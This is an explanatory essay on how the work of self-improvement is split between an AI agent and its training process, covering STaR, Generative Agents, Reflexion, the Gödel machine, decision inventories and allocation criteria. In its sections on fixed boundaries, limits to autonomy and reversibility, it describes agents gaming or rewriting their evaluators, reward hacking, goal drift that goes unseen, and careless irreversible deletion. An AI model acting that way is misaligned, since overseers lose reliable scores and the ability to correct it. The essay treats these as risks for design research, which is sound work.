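# Dividing the work of self-improvement between an AI model and its training process

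## What a self-improving system has to decide

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself. In most machine learning, engineers collect the data, pick a training method, run it, test the result and decide whether to release it. In a self-improving system, the model does some of this work. A language model may write the practice problems for its own next round of training, score its own answers, or edit the program it runs inside. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) ask in *Position* how much of the work, and which parts, to hand over to the model. Most of the experiments that bear on this question date from 2025 and 2026.

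The ambition to build machines that improve themselves is decades old. Alan Turing described a "child machine" that would learn from reward and punishment, and in 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines designing better machines in an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the early learning programs improved their play or their predictions while their learning algorithms stayed as people had written them. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, went further. It stored its own rules of thumb as code, which it could modify and test. But it depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Having the program propose changes to itself and a person judge them is one of many ways to divide the work of self-improvement.

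### Weights, scaffold and training process

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model called once produces an answer and retains nothing. To do longer work, it needs a scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, made up of the prompts, code, tools and memory around it. The model and its scaffold together make up the agent. A coding agent's scaffold, for instance, might consist of standing instructions, a command line, a file editor, notes on earlier attempts and a loop that feeds each result back to the model.

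Ren and colleagues write the agent at time *t* as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic (routing, scheduling, safety constraints). They leave out the agent's working state, such as its current plan, because that usually disappears when the task ends. Under this definition, an agent that corrects a mistake halfway through a task has not improved itself unless it also changes its weights or scaffold, for example by writing the lesson into its permanent memory.

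An agent can get from Aₜ to Aₜ₊₁ by two routes:

- **Changing the weights.** The scaffold stays the same and a learning algorithm updates θ, using signals that the agent's own activity produced. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model attempts problems and then trains on those of its own chains of reasoning that reached the right answer. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slower and costlier, with stable effects that spread across many tasks.
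- **Changing the scaffold.** The weights stay the same and the agent gains a new prompt, tool, memory or control routine. Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays the game Minecraft, saves each skill it learns as a short program and calls it again later. Changes of this sort are faster to make and easier to undo, and they depend more on context.

Either route needs a training process, which here means everything outside the agent that produces and selects its next version: the data, the update rule, the evaluation and the selection. This is broader than the everyday sense of "training", which refers only to weights. STaR's training process includes the answer key, and that of an agent that rewrites its own code includes the tests run on each new version and the rule for picking which version to build on next.

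The line between agent and training process can move. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for the field, lists the model, the harness, the environment and the improver among the things that a self-improving system may modify. The improver is the part that makes the modifications, and a designer can either let the agent change it or prevent the agent from doing so. The editable boundary is the line between what an agent may change in itself and what stays fixed.

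### Thinking about one's own thinking

Psychologists have studied a similar division inside a single mind. In 1979, John Flavell set out metacognition, often described as thinking about thinking, as a field of research. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave it a structure that later work still uses. They split cognition into an object-level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the object-level. In control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops a process in the object-level. Control by itself gives the meta-level no information, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring.

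Nelson and Narens's main example is a student preparing for an exam. She sets a standard of mastery, studies an item, judges how well she knows it, and either moves on or picks a strategy and studies some more. Her judgment can be badly wrong. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, college students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it with 100% accuracy, but they recalled 49% of the items. The experiment allowed only one study session per item, and Nelson and Narens note that people routinely learn things to mastery, so the result doesn't measure what learners can achieve over time. It shows that learners with full control over when to stop can still stop far too early because they monitor their own knowledge poorly.

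"Metacognition" has no settled meaning for language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found in their literature review, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that many papers apply the word to any model that looks over its answer and revises it, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind stay closer to psychology in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, defining metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes together with its ability to monitor and control them. Their definition depends on what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They recommend testing the whole system with its tools, because people don't deploy the model alone.

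Liu and van der Schaar put learning itself in the place of the object-level. The lower process is an agent attempting tasks and learning from them, and the upper process steers that learning. This excludes a good deal of what often passes for metacognition. Reflexion, a method in which an agent reads feedback on a failed attempt and tries again, operates on the lower level in their account, because it improves performance on one task and leaves the way of learning alone. Metacognitive learning, as they define it, is a continuous process with three parts:

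- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, what the tasks demand and which learning strategies are available.
- **Planning**, which covers both what to learn and how to learn it.
- **Evaluation** of whether the learning is working, which feeds back into later plans.

They illustrate it with an athlete taking up a new sport. She starts with the knowledge that her endurance is good and her agility limited, that the sport calls for ball handling, and that in her old sport it paid to master the fundamentals first. She uses this knowledge to plan drills that run from basic to complex. As she practises, she evaluates her progress by tracking how many of her passes succeed, and when practising alone stops helping, she changes the plan and looks for a coach.

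### Who makes the decision

Under this definition, either the agent or someone else can direct the learning. The athlete might assess herself, write her own drills and keep her own statistics, or a coach might do all three while she just trains. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition intrinsic when the agent performs it and extrinsic when a mechanism or person outside the agent does. They count most existing self-improving agents as largely extrinsic. STaR does not assess its own abilities, and its developers fixed its learning method and test of success. Voyager keeps track of its skills and picks its next task, but it always acquires skills the same way. Liu and van der Schaar want agents to perform more of these functions themselves, because they think fixed outside mechanisms fit poorly once the agent or its tasks have changed.

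Liu and van der Schaar argue that whether something an agent does counts as intrinsic depends on who exercises control during learning, not on where the capacity came from. They are answering the objection that people write the code and prompts of every agent, so if a prompt says "reflect on your progress and plan what to learn next", the reflection looks like the programmer's doing and nothing an agent does could count as intrinsic. Athletes who learned from a teacher how to write a training plan still write the plan themselves. Similarly, an agent instructed to choose its own exercises makes the choice intrinsically if its choice determines what it practises.

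The reply seems right, and it gives a usable test. We can hold the outside machinery constant, let the agent decide differently, and see whether the course of learning changes. The reply also makes the distinction a matter of degree. If a prompt tells an agent to pick the task it failed most recently, the agent does the picking, but the rule leaves it almost nothing to decide.

Ren and colleagues use "intrinsic" differently from Liu and van der Schaar, applying it to training signals that come from the model itself, such as examples it has written or critiques of its own output. If a model generates all of its training data but a rule that people wrote decides which examples to keep, the signal is intrinsic in Ren and colleagues' sense, while the decision about what to learn from is still extrinsic in Liu and van der Schaar's.

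### Seven decisions

An engineer has to assign each piece of work to a component or person, and "planning" and "evaluation" are too coarse for that. Self-improvement breaks down further into seven decisions, or metacognitive functions.

| Function | For the athlete | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing ability | Is agility or ball handling the weak point? | Which kinds of problem does the agent solve, and how reliably? |
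| Choosing tasks | Which drill comes next? | Which problems should it practise on? |
| Choosing the learning method | Practise alone or with a coach? | Update the weights, store a note or write a tool? |
| Revising the improvement procedure | Is the way she plans her training any good? | Should the code or prompt that proposes changes itself change? |
| Judging progress | Are more passes succeeding? | Which tests or judges score the new version? |
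| Keeping or rejecting changes | Stay with the new technique or return to the old? | Does the new version replace the old one? |
| Setting goals and limits | What is the training for, and which risks are off the table? | What counts as better, and what may the agent never alter? |

The first three rows and the fifth closely follow Liu and van der Schaar's framework. Revising the improvement procedure has its own row because it changes how the system learns, while choosing a method only uses the existing learning process. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots. One loop carries out the task, a second updates the robot's skills, and a third changes the procedure for making those updates. The third loop might, for example, replace imitation of demonstrations with reinforcement learning (training by reward) once imitation has stopped improving a skill. The effect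 of such a change shows up only in later rounds of improvement, so it is harder to tell whether the change helped.

Keeping or rejecting changes matters more for software than for athletes, because a saved copy of an agent's earlier version can be restored at any time, while an athlete cannot restore last month's body. Scoring a new version and deciding whether to keep it are separate steps. The evaluator, which may be a set of tests, human labels or another model, produces a score. A gate, which is a rule that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it, uses that score to accept or reject the change. The same scores lead to different agents under a strict gate and a lenient one.

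Goals and limits come last in the table, but every other row depends on them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) defines a self-improving system as one that takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Without a standard, a change to the system can't be called an improvement.

### Why some part always stays fixed

If fixed outside mechanisms hold an agent back, one remedy is to add a supervisor that can improve those mechanisms. For example, a task agent might solve problems while a fixed meta agent proposes changes to it. The task agent can then improve only in the ways that the meta agent's design allows. A meta-meta agent could improve the meta agent, but then its own design would set the limit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) observes that each new level just moves the problem up by one, and the levels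 never end.

The way out on paper is to let the top level work on itself. The purest version is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described as a mathematical design. Its initial program contains a routine for acting in the world and a second routine that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program itself and a utility function *u*, a numerical measure of expected future success. It looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that

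u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is).

The machine carries out the rewrite only when it has such a proof. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality removes the need for further supervisors. Leaving the program as it is means continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof has already compared the candidate with everything the searcher might still find. The proof also has to account for all the machine's later changes, since the rewrite may affect how it makes them. One proof therefore covers every level of supervision, which Schmidhuber describes as the meta-levels collapsing into one.

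Even this machine cannot change everything about itself. It cannot rewrite the parts of storage that the hardware reserves, such as the clock, and it can replace its utility function only with one that is provably better by the old one's standard. It must also skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove, which in practice has kept the design theoretical.

Systems that people have built use tests instead of proofs, and they keep more fixed. Zhang and colleagues put the task agent and the meta agent into one program that can edit all of itself, but it cannot change the underlying model, the task data, the evaluator or the number of rounds. In *SelfSearch* (2026), the agent edits a repository that contains its own code, while a runtime outside the repository sets the model, its settings and its execution limits, and keeps records of past episodes that the agent can read but not alter. *Grounded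 Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system with an additional level. A proposer suggests changes to a robot agent, and a meta-proposer rewrites the proposer's instructions for analysing failures and writing proposals. The same language model serves as the robot agent, the proposer and the meta-proposer. The evaluator and the loop that runs the meta-proposer stay fixed.

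Zhang and colleagues conclude that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment or objective. But much of what these systems hold fixed is fixed by choice. A program could in principle edit its own evaluator, and Zhang and colleagues prevent this for safety, to stop the agent from gaming its score, and to keep runs comparable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats this choice as important because a system that improves against a fixed outside evaluator tends to converge, and people can measure its progress. If the system also rewrites the criteria for improvement, it is not guaranteed to converge, and its scores before and after the rewrite no longer measure the same thing.

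The regress therefore shows that something must stay fixed, but not what. An agent might choose all its own tasks but be tested on a suite it cannot alter, or it might follow a human-written curriculum but grade its own work. Both designs are easy to build, and they fail in different ways, so where to draw the boundary is a separate question for each of the seven functions.

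## Recording who makes each decision

Any allocation of the seven functions starts with an inventory of how the system works now. For each function, the designer answers four questions:

- **Who decides during the run?** The answer may be the agent, a person, a fixed rule or nobody. If a person wrote a rule beforehand and then left it alone, the entry is the rule.
- **What can the decider see?** An agent choosing its next exercise might have a full record of its attempts or only the latest failure.
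- **What can it change?** Permission to write notes gives an agent much less reach than permission to rewrite its own prompts.
- **Who could overrule it?** This might be a user who can redirect the agent, or a developer who can stop the run.

The answers should come from the code and logs where possible, because a phrase like "the agent reflects" can mean that the agent chose to reflect or that a timer someone set triggered the reflection. Two older systems show how the inventory works.

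### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to teach models to reason step by step without paying people to write thousands of worked solutions. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it a large set of problems with correct answers, plus a few problems with the reasoning written out as examples. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The model attempts the problems, writing its reasoning and then an answer.
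2. A filter compares the answers with the answer key and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
3. For each failed problem, the loop shows the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model gets there, the loop removes the hint and keeps the reasoning, as though the model had found it unaided.
4. A script finetunes the model on everything kept, meaning that it trains the weights further on those examples. It starts from the original weights each time, to avoid overfitting.
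5. The new model takes over for the next round, and the rounds continue until performance levels off.

Without the hints, the loop gets no training signal from problems that the model fails, so progress ends once it stops solving new ones.

The method worked well for its time. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J reached 72.5% with STaR, compared with 60.0% when trained to give answers directly. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0%.

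The model made almost none of the decisions behind this improvement. Its ability did affect what it trained on, since 78.2% of the CommonsenseQA training problems entered the final round through its own reasoning and another 8.5% through hints. But the method never prompts the model to identify what it finds hard or what it should practise. The amount of training followed a preset schedule, usually 40 steps in the first round and 20% more in each round after that. Zelikman and colleagues themselves added longer sums to the training data to see whether the model could learn them.

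The filter also checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a guess on a question with five options passes about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get more training data by sampling more varied attempts, but the resulting models were worse because more of the correct answers rested on bad reasoning. They left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

### Generative Agents

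In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town with 25 characters and used the language model gpt-3.5-turbo to generate their thoughts and actions. They wanted the characters to behave believably, not to improve at anything. The system still belongs in the history of self-improvement because the characters' experiences change how they later plan and act.

Everything a character observes goes into its memory, along with an importance rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns. When the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the scaffold starts a reflection, which happens two or three times per simulated day. The scaffold shows the model the 100 latest memories and prompts it for three high-level questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for five insights that cite the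 memories supporting them. One character, Klaus, concluded that he was dedicated to his research on gentrification. The insights go back into memory, where later plans and reflections can use them.

The model also writes each character's plan for the day. As events occur, the scaffold prompts it to decide whether the character should react or carry on, and if the character reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that moment. Users can intervene by speaking as a character's "inner voice". For example, a character named John ran for election after a user told him he was going to.

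Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank the characters' interview answers by believability. On a rating scale similar to the one used in chess, the full system scored 29.89 and a version without access to reflections scored 26.88. Both versions drew on memories from the same simulation, which had run with reflection switched on. The comparison therefore shows that reflections helped characters answer questions, but not whether reflecting changed what they later experienced and learned.

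The table gives the inventory for both systems. It adds one row for Voyager, the Minecraft agent.

| System and function | Who decides during the run | What the decider sees | What it can change | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **STaR:** assessing ability | Fixed answer check | Final answers and the answer key | Which problems get hints | Developers |
| Choosing tasks | Fixed dataset and filter | Final answers and the answer key | The round's training data | Developers |
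| Choosing the learning method | Fixed training script | The filtered examples | The weights | Developers |
| Revising the improvement procedure | Nobody | – | – | Developers, between runs |
| Judging progress | Developers | Accuracy over the rounds | When to stop | – |
| Keeping or rejecting changes | Fixed rule: the newest model takes over | No quality score | The model used next | Developers |
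| Setting goals and limits | Nobody; the answer key sets the goal beforehand | – | – | Developers |
| **Generative Agents:** assessing ability | Character, about its traits more than its skills | Retrieved memories | Its memory | User |
| Choosing tasks | Character | Its description and recent experience | Its plan | User, as "inner voice" |
| Choosing the learning method | Fixed reflection routine | Importance ratings | When reflection starts | Designers |
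| Revising the improvement procedure | Nobody | – | – | Designers, between runs |
| Judging progress | Nobody | – | – | Designers |
| Keeping or rejecting changes | Fixed rules: store everything, then rank it for retrieval | Recency, importance and relevance | Which memories reach the model | Designers |
| Setting goals and limits | Character, starting from a description that people wrote | Retrieved memories | Its aims, but not its limits | User and designers |
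| **Voyager:** choosing tasks | Agent | Its recorded skills and the candidate tasks | Its next task | Developers |

The characters in Generative Agents decide what they do, but not how they learn. Calling the whole system "intrinsic" or "extrinsic" would hide this difference.

### Common mistakes in the inventory

The word "reflection" causes many mistakes. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with three parts: an actor that attempts a task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a model that writes a note on what went wrong. The actor reads the notes and retries the task, but the weights don't change. In a text-based household game, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. An agent that retried without writing notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

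The decision to reflect should not be recorded as the agent's own. In the best-performing version for the household game, a hand-written rule started a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. The scaffold kept only the last three notes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses this design, with a score of zero as the trigger and a memory of three notes.

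A scripted prompt can still leave decisions to the agent, so the inventory needs separate entries for when the agent reflects, what it concludes and what happens as a result. The timing is harder to classify in Generative Agents, because the model's own importance ratings trigger reflection. But the model is told only to rate how mundane or poignant a memory is, so it affects the timing without choosing it.

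The inventory should also separate reflection on a task from reflection on how learning is going. Reflexion does only the first kind. For example, an agent using it might write a note to look in a different drawer. Liu and van der Schaar give an example of the second kind, in which an agent compares its gains from memory with its gains from finetuning.

Liu and van der Schaar count the reflections in Generative Agents as metacognitive because the reflections draw on many experiences and shape behaviour over the long term. That seems generous by their own standard, because Klaus's insight is about his interests, and the reflection prompts include no question about whether his way of remembering or planning works well. The table therefore lists "nobody" as the judge of progress.

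Inventories can also miss parts that never change, especially frozen weights. Park and colleagues found their characters too polite and cooperative, and suspected that the underlying model's instruction training was the cause. Isabella, who was organising a Valentine's Day party, rarely refused suggestions that didn't suit her, including a Shakespeare reading, and eventually said she was very interested in literature. An entry reading "the character sets its own goals" is accurate but incomplete, because it omits a tendency that reflection could not remove from the weights. Inventories can miss answer keys too. When Reflexion answered factual questions, the agent relied on the environment to determine whether it should try again, by comparing each answer with the correct one.

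### Testing whether the agent really decides

An inventory records how a system is supposed to work. To check an entry, a designer can alter the agent's state or evidence and see whether its decision changes. Suppose an agent is meant to choose its next exercise from a record of past failures. The designer saves the run just before the choice, edits the record to show failures in geometry instead of algebra, and lets the agent choose again. The designer also repeats the run with the original record to see how much the choice varies by chance, and with an edit that leaves the content unchanged, such as new formatting, to see whether any edit would have the same effect.

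If the agent says it is switching to geometry and then trains on geometry, it controls the choice of task. If the next training batch is still algebra, something else does. This test can't be applied to STaR, because no step uses the model's view of what it should practise. Changing the answer key, however, would immediately change what the model trains on.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes measuring metacognition with this kind of disturbance. The procedure varies the difficulty of an existing task, includes tasks that have no solution, and asks the agent to predict its own performance. A score from 0 to 1 could then combine how well the agent's confidence matches its results with whether it spends more computation on tasks it judges harder. The second measure matters because an agent could predict its failures accurately without changing its behavior.

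The October 2026 paper reports no experimental results. Its example scores are estimates, and Upreti and colleagues leave the benchmark to future work. Their procedure covers only single runs of a task, so anyone studying self-improvement would have to extend it to decisions that affect later rounds of learning.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this type in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They studied four systems that learn by storing experience while their weights stay frozen. Some experience was stored raw, as full records of earlier successes, and some was condensed into short lessons. The researchers emptied the stored text, scrambled it or replaced it with irrelevant material. On most tasks, altering the raw records lowered performance sharply, while altering the lessons made little difference. One system, ReasoningBank, stores only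 lessons. Removing them entirely made it worse at web tasks, but replacing their content with strings of meaningless symbols did little harm, so having some text in that position seemed to help regardless of what it said.

An inventory that says an agent "decides on the basis of its lessons" may therefore be wrong, because the agent can see the lessons without using them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to vague lessons, the model's tendency to focus on the current attempt, and tasks that it can already do from its training. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 62% with the stored experience intact and between 63% and 65% under all seven kinds of disturbance. Their main measure was task success, but an agent can make different choices and succeed just as often, so a designer should compare the decisions as well as the scores.

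An agent may also read its evidence correctly and fail to act on it. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) measured how 16 models performed in different subjects, then gave them tasks that they could attempt or hand over. The main measure was how often a model attempted a task in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong. This rate was 60.0% when models had no information about their abilities and 60.5% when Wang showed them their scores. Adding an instruction on how to act on the scores lowered the rate to 51.4%. When an outside program used the same scores to force the handover, the rate fell to 14.3%.

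Some of that last drop is automatic, since a model can't fail at a task that the program has taken away. Also, 38.7% of the handovers were unnecessary. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The comparison between the first two conditions is more informative, because the models' decisions barely changed when the evidence did. For these models, an inventory that recorded only what the agent could see would have overstated the agent's control.

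## Criteria for deciding who should carry a function

An inventory shows who currently makes each decision in a system, but not who should. For the models in Wang's MIRROR experiment, it was safer to have an outside program decide whether to attempt a task or hand it over. The reverse could be true for a stronger model, or in a domain where nobody has written a good program. A designer therefore needs criteria that apply to one function at a time and can lead to different conclusions for different agents.

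### The case for moving functions into the agent

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, describe two situations in which fixed outside mechanisms hold an agent back. One is a change of domain. Any outside mechanism contains assumptions about the tasks its designers had in mind. STaR's filter, for example, needs an answer key, which a robot learning fine motor skills doesn't have. Engineers have to redesign the mechanism each time the domain changes, so their time limits how much the agent can improve.

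The other situation can arise within a single domain, when the agent outgrows the mechanism. An athlete new to a sport improves through simple corrections, but later needs subtler ones. An agent learns nothing more from a fixed set of exercises once it can solve them all. Liu and van der Schaar also point to the "generation-verification gap", in which a model's ability to produce answers outpaces its ability to check them.

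A result from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control, supports part of this case. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety to AI agents. The variety V of a system is the logarithm of the number of states it can be in. If a regulator R tries to hold a system E steady, the variety left over in the outcome is at least

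V(E) − V(R).

Suppose an agent can run into eight learning problems, each of which needs a different remedy, and the outside mechanism has only two remedies. The variety of the problems, V(E), is 3 bits and the variety of the remedies, V(R), is 1 bit. At least 2 bits remain, so there are at least four different outcomes where the designer wanted one. Better tuning can't fix this, so the mechanism needs more remedies.

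But the law concerns the number of remedies, regardless of who holds them. An outside mechanism with eight remedies would meet the condition just as well as an agent with eight, and either could still choose the wrong one. Liu and van der Schaar's two arguments have the same limit, because they mainly count against mechanisms that never change, and an outside mechanism can change. For example, a scheduler can make the exercises harder whenever the agent's success rate passes 80%, without the agent making that decision. The function could also go to a second agent. *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, a 2026 paper on engineering design, proposes both a design agent that monitors its own thinking and a separate agent that helps it do so.

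Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that an agent's initial metacognitive abilities may not stay sufficient as it evolves. Moving a decision into the agent also doesn't supply missing information. If a new domain has no answer key, an agent that grades its own work must do so without one. The case for giving a function to the agent is therefore strongest when the agent has information that an outside mechanism can't easily use, such as a long record of why its attempts failed, and when conditions change too often for people to keep up.

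### The case against full autonomy

Liu and van der Schaar warn against giving agents control of everything about their own learning, because such agents could get trapped in unproductive loops, where they go on learning without meaningful improvement. For example, an agent that chooses its own exercises and measures progress by its success rate could keep practising what it already does well. Its success rate would be high, and nothing inside the loop would show that it had stopped improving.

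Research on self-correction makes this risk plausible. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) concludes from earlier work that models' self-correction is fragile and often depends on prompts, verifiers or other outside support. It also warns that a poor critique can steer a revision away from a good answer. Even a well-built loop can stop producing gains. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, the agent came to need fewer requests for its work, but this gain came in one or two accepted changes and then levelled off. The evaluator was outside the loop, so the agent could not hide a plateau by changing how it was scored.

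The other danger is drift from human aims. An agent might find ways to score well without doing what people wanted (reward hacking), or its goals might change. Liu and van der Schaar add that people often can't see the decisions that shape what an agent learns, so drift could go unnoticed for a long time. Drift also compounds, because a changed goal affects how the agent judges every later round of training, whereas a badly chosen exercise wastes only one round.

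The risks of loops and drift depend on which functions the agent carries. Loops are a risk mainly when the same agent chooses the work and judges the results, and drift is most serious when the agent can revise its goals. Neither risk is a reason to stop an agent from choosing its own exercises when an outside test measures the results. Under full human control, the work can go only as fast as people can supervise it. Liu and van der Schaar therefore favour sharing the functions between people and agents.

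They compare STaR, Voyager and Generative Agents, in order of how much the agent decides, and suggest that the systems that leave more to the agent made more sustained progress, particularly in the diversity and novelty of what they could do. They call these observations preliminary and say that rigorous, systematic studies are needed. The caution is justified because the three systems differ in almost every way, including whether they are meant to get better at a skill at all. Voyager's advantage over a curriculum designed by experts is better evidence, since that comparison concerns who picks the tasks, but it only supports letting the agent pick tasks in one game.

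### Measuring scalability and adaptability

Liu and van der Schaar mainly criticize outside mechanisms for scaling and adapting badly. Scaling and adaptation can both be measured.

A designer can measure scalability by counting the **human decisions needed per accepted improvement**. A human decision is any point where the process needs a person's judgment to continue, such as approving a change, settling a disputed label, adding tasks or repairing a stalled run. An accepted improvement is a change that passes the gate. Designs being compared must face the same gate, because a lenient one would let trivial changes through and make a design look scalable. The count should also include the work of setting up the process. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* observes that human effort is moving from doing tasks to specifying the conditions under which an agent may improve at them, and a count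 of approvals alone would miss that setup work.

For adaptability, the measure is the **share of the gain retained after a change of domain without redesign**. The designer runs the improvement process in its original domain and records what fraction of the agent's initial errors it removes. The same process then runs in a new domain, with the same budget and no changes by engineers. The measure is

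R = (fraction of errors removed in the new domain) / (fraction removed in the original domain).

An R of 1 means the process works as well in the new domain as in the old one. A hard new domain lowers R for every design, so R is useful only for comparing designs on the same pair of domains. It measures whether the process still produces improvement, not whether the agent remembers its old skills.

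The two measures can conflict. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two designs differ only in who chooses the practice tasks. In one, a fixed rule picks tasks from a prepared pool. In the other, the agent invents its own tasks, and people review the unusual ones.

| Illustrative figures | Fixed rule chooses | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions, original domain | 10 | 50 |
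| Accepted improvements, original domain | 20 | 25 |
| **Human decisions per accepted improvement** | **0.5** | **2.0** |
| Error rate, original domain | 40% → 20% | 40% → 22% |
| Error rate, new domain | 60% → 54% | 60% → 42% |
| **Share of gain retained (R)** | **0.20** | **0.67** |

The fixed rule removes 50% of the errors in the original domain but only 10% in the new one, so its R is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. The agent removes 45% in the original domain and 30% in the new one, so its R is 0.67. The agent is more adaptable but less scalable than the rule.

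The better choice depends on how often the domain changes. Suppose engineers must make 60 decisions to redesign the rule for a new domain, after which it again needs 0.5 human decisions per accepted improvement, while the agent needs 2.0 in every domain. To get *n* accepted improvements in a new domain, the rule then takes 60 + 0.5*n* human decisions and the agent takes 2*n*. These are equal when *n* is 40, so redesigning the rule takes less human effort if the system stays in each domain for more than 40 improvements, and letting the agent choose takes less if it moves on sooner.

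### Five further criteria

A design could do well on both measures and still give the agent a function it performs badly or dangerously. Five more criteria guard against this.

**Can someone check the result independently?** If an agent chooses its own exercises, people can still test the resulting agent on problems it has never seen. If the agent also writes the test, a good score is much weaker evidence. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, an automatic check screens each new method for proposing changes and rejects any text that mentions the held-out tests, names particular tasks or contains an instruction to weaken a check. The method then goes through validation, but validation uses the same sequences of robot skills as training, and the model that rewrites the method reads the results. The paper therefore doesn't count validation as held-out evidence, and keeps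 a final test set that the loop can't access.

**Does the agent beat a good handcrafted rule?** The agent should be compared with the best rule a competent engineer could write in reasonable time, using the same information and computing budget. Random choice is too weak a comparison because nobody would deploy it. Liu and van der Schaar report that agents guided by curiosity or a sense of what they can learn often choose tasks better than handwritten formulas do. In MIRROR, however, the rule was better at preventing failures. The result may change with each new model, so the comparison is worth repeating.

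**How much harm does a wrong decision do?** This includes the direct harm and the harm to later rounds that build on the mistake. A useless exercise wastes a little computing time. A faulty evaluator does far more harm because it can approve many bad changes before anyone notices. An agent that makes slightly more mistakes than a person may still be the better choice for frequent decisions where a mistake does little harm, but the worse choice for rare decisions with serious consequences.

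**Can the decision be reversed?** Restoring an earlier copy of an agent helps only if engineers discover the problem, and it discards any good changes made since. Actions in the outside world may be impossible to undo. Wang and colleagues describe agents that treat a "Confirm Delete" button no differently from a "Next" button, and recommend that agents pause for human approval before high-risk actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) includes reversibility in its five levels of autonomy, which describe what an organisation permits an agent to do and may be less than the agent is capable of. At the third level, an agent may act without approval only if people can return to a previous step or have some other way to limit the damage.

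**Do trials stay comparable?** If an agent changes its tasks, computing budget and scoring method at once, nobody can tell which change helped. Zhang and colleagues keep the task data and the evaluator fixed partly for this reason. But Liu and van der Schaar note that tests must change as an agent improves, or they will stop distinguishing better versions from worse ones. A designer can meet both needs by adding harder tests while still running a fixed set of old ones.

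These criteria can override the first two. If a wrong decision would be very harmful and nobody could detect or reverse it, the decision should stay outside the agent, even if handing it over would save human effort. Changes to the system's goals usually fall into this group. Where mistakes are minor, visible and reversible, as they often are in choosing practice tasks, the choice can rest on scalability and adaptability.

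### Stability and adaptivity

A system that learns has to change without losing what already works. Finetuning on new tasks can erase old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Liu and van der Schaar mention two partial remedies. One mixes old experiences into the new training data, and the other penalises updates that move the model too far from its earlier behaviour. Both protect old skills by limiting how much the model can change. Decisions about learning involve the same tension. A fixed curriculum is predictable but may become useless, while one that the agent rewrites after every failure may never run long enough to teach anything.

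Wang and colleagues point out that self-improvement makes the problem harder because the agent may be modifying the mechanisms that keep it reliable. They propose a solution based on Ashby's "ultrastability", which uses two feedback loops. The fast inner loop keeps the system within an acceptable range, using existing knowledge. The slow outer loop changes that range, but only when the system keeps leaving it despite the inner loop's corrections.

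For a coding agent, the inner loop might show the model the original specification every 20 to 50 steps, along with lists of what is finished, pending and failing. The model responds to a single failed test by fixing the code, but if the number of failures doesn't fall over several checkpoints in a row, the outer loop reformulates the goal or calls in a person.

This arrangement seems only to move the trade-off into the choice of threshold, although Wang and colleagues say it resolves the trade-off. If two bad checkpoints are enough to start the outer loop, bad luck will often trigger a needless revision. If the threshold is twenty, the agent may waste a long time on a plan that can't work. Having two loops does make the choice explicit, and it lets a designer assign each loop separately. For example, an agent could handle routine corrections while a person or a stricter gate controls changes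 to the plan.

### What human factors research adds

Engineers faced a similar problem when they began to automate aircraft and factories. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, calls this problem function allocation. Its most famous document is a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list's 11 statements, which amount to the following comparison.

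| People were better at | The machines of 1951 were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
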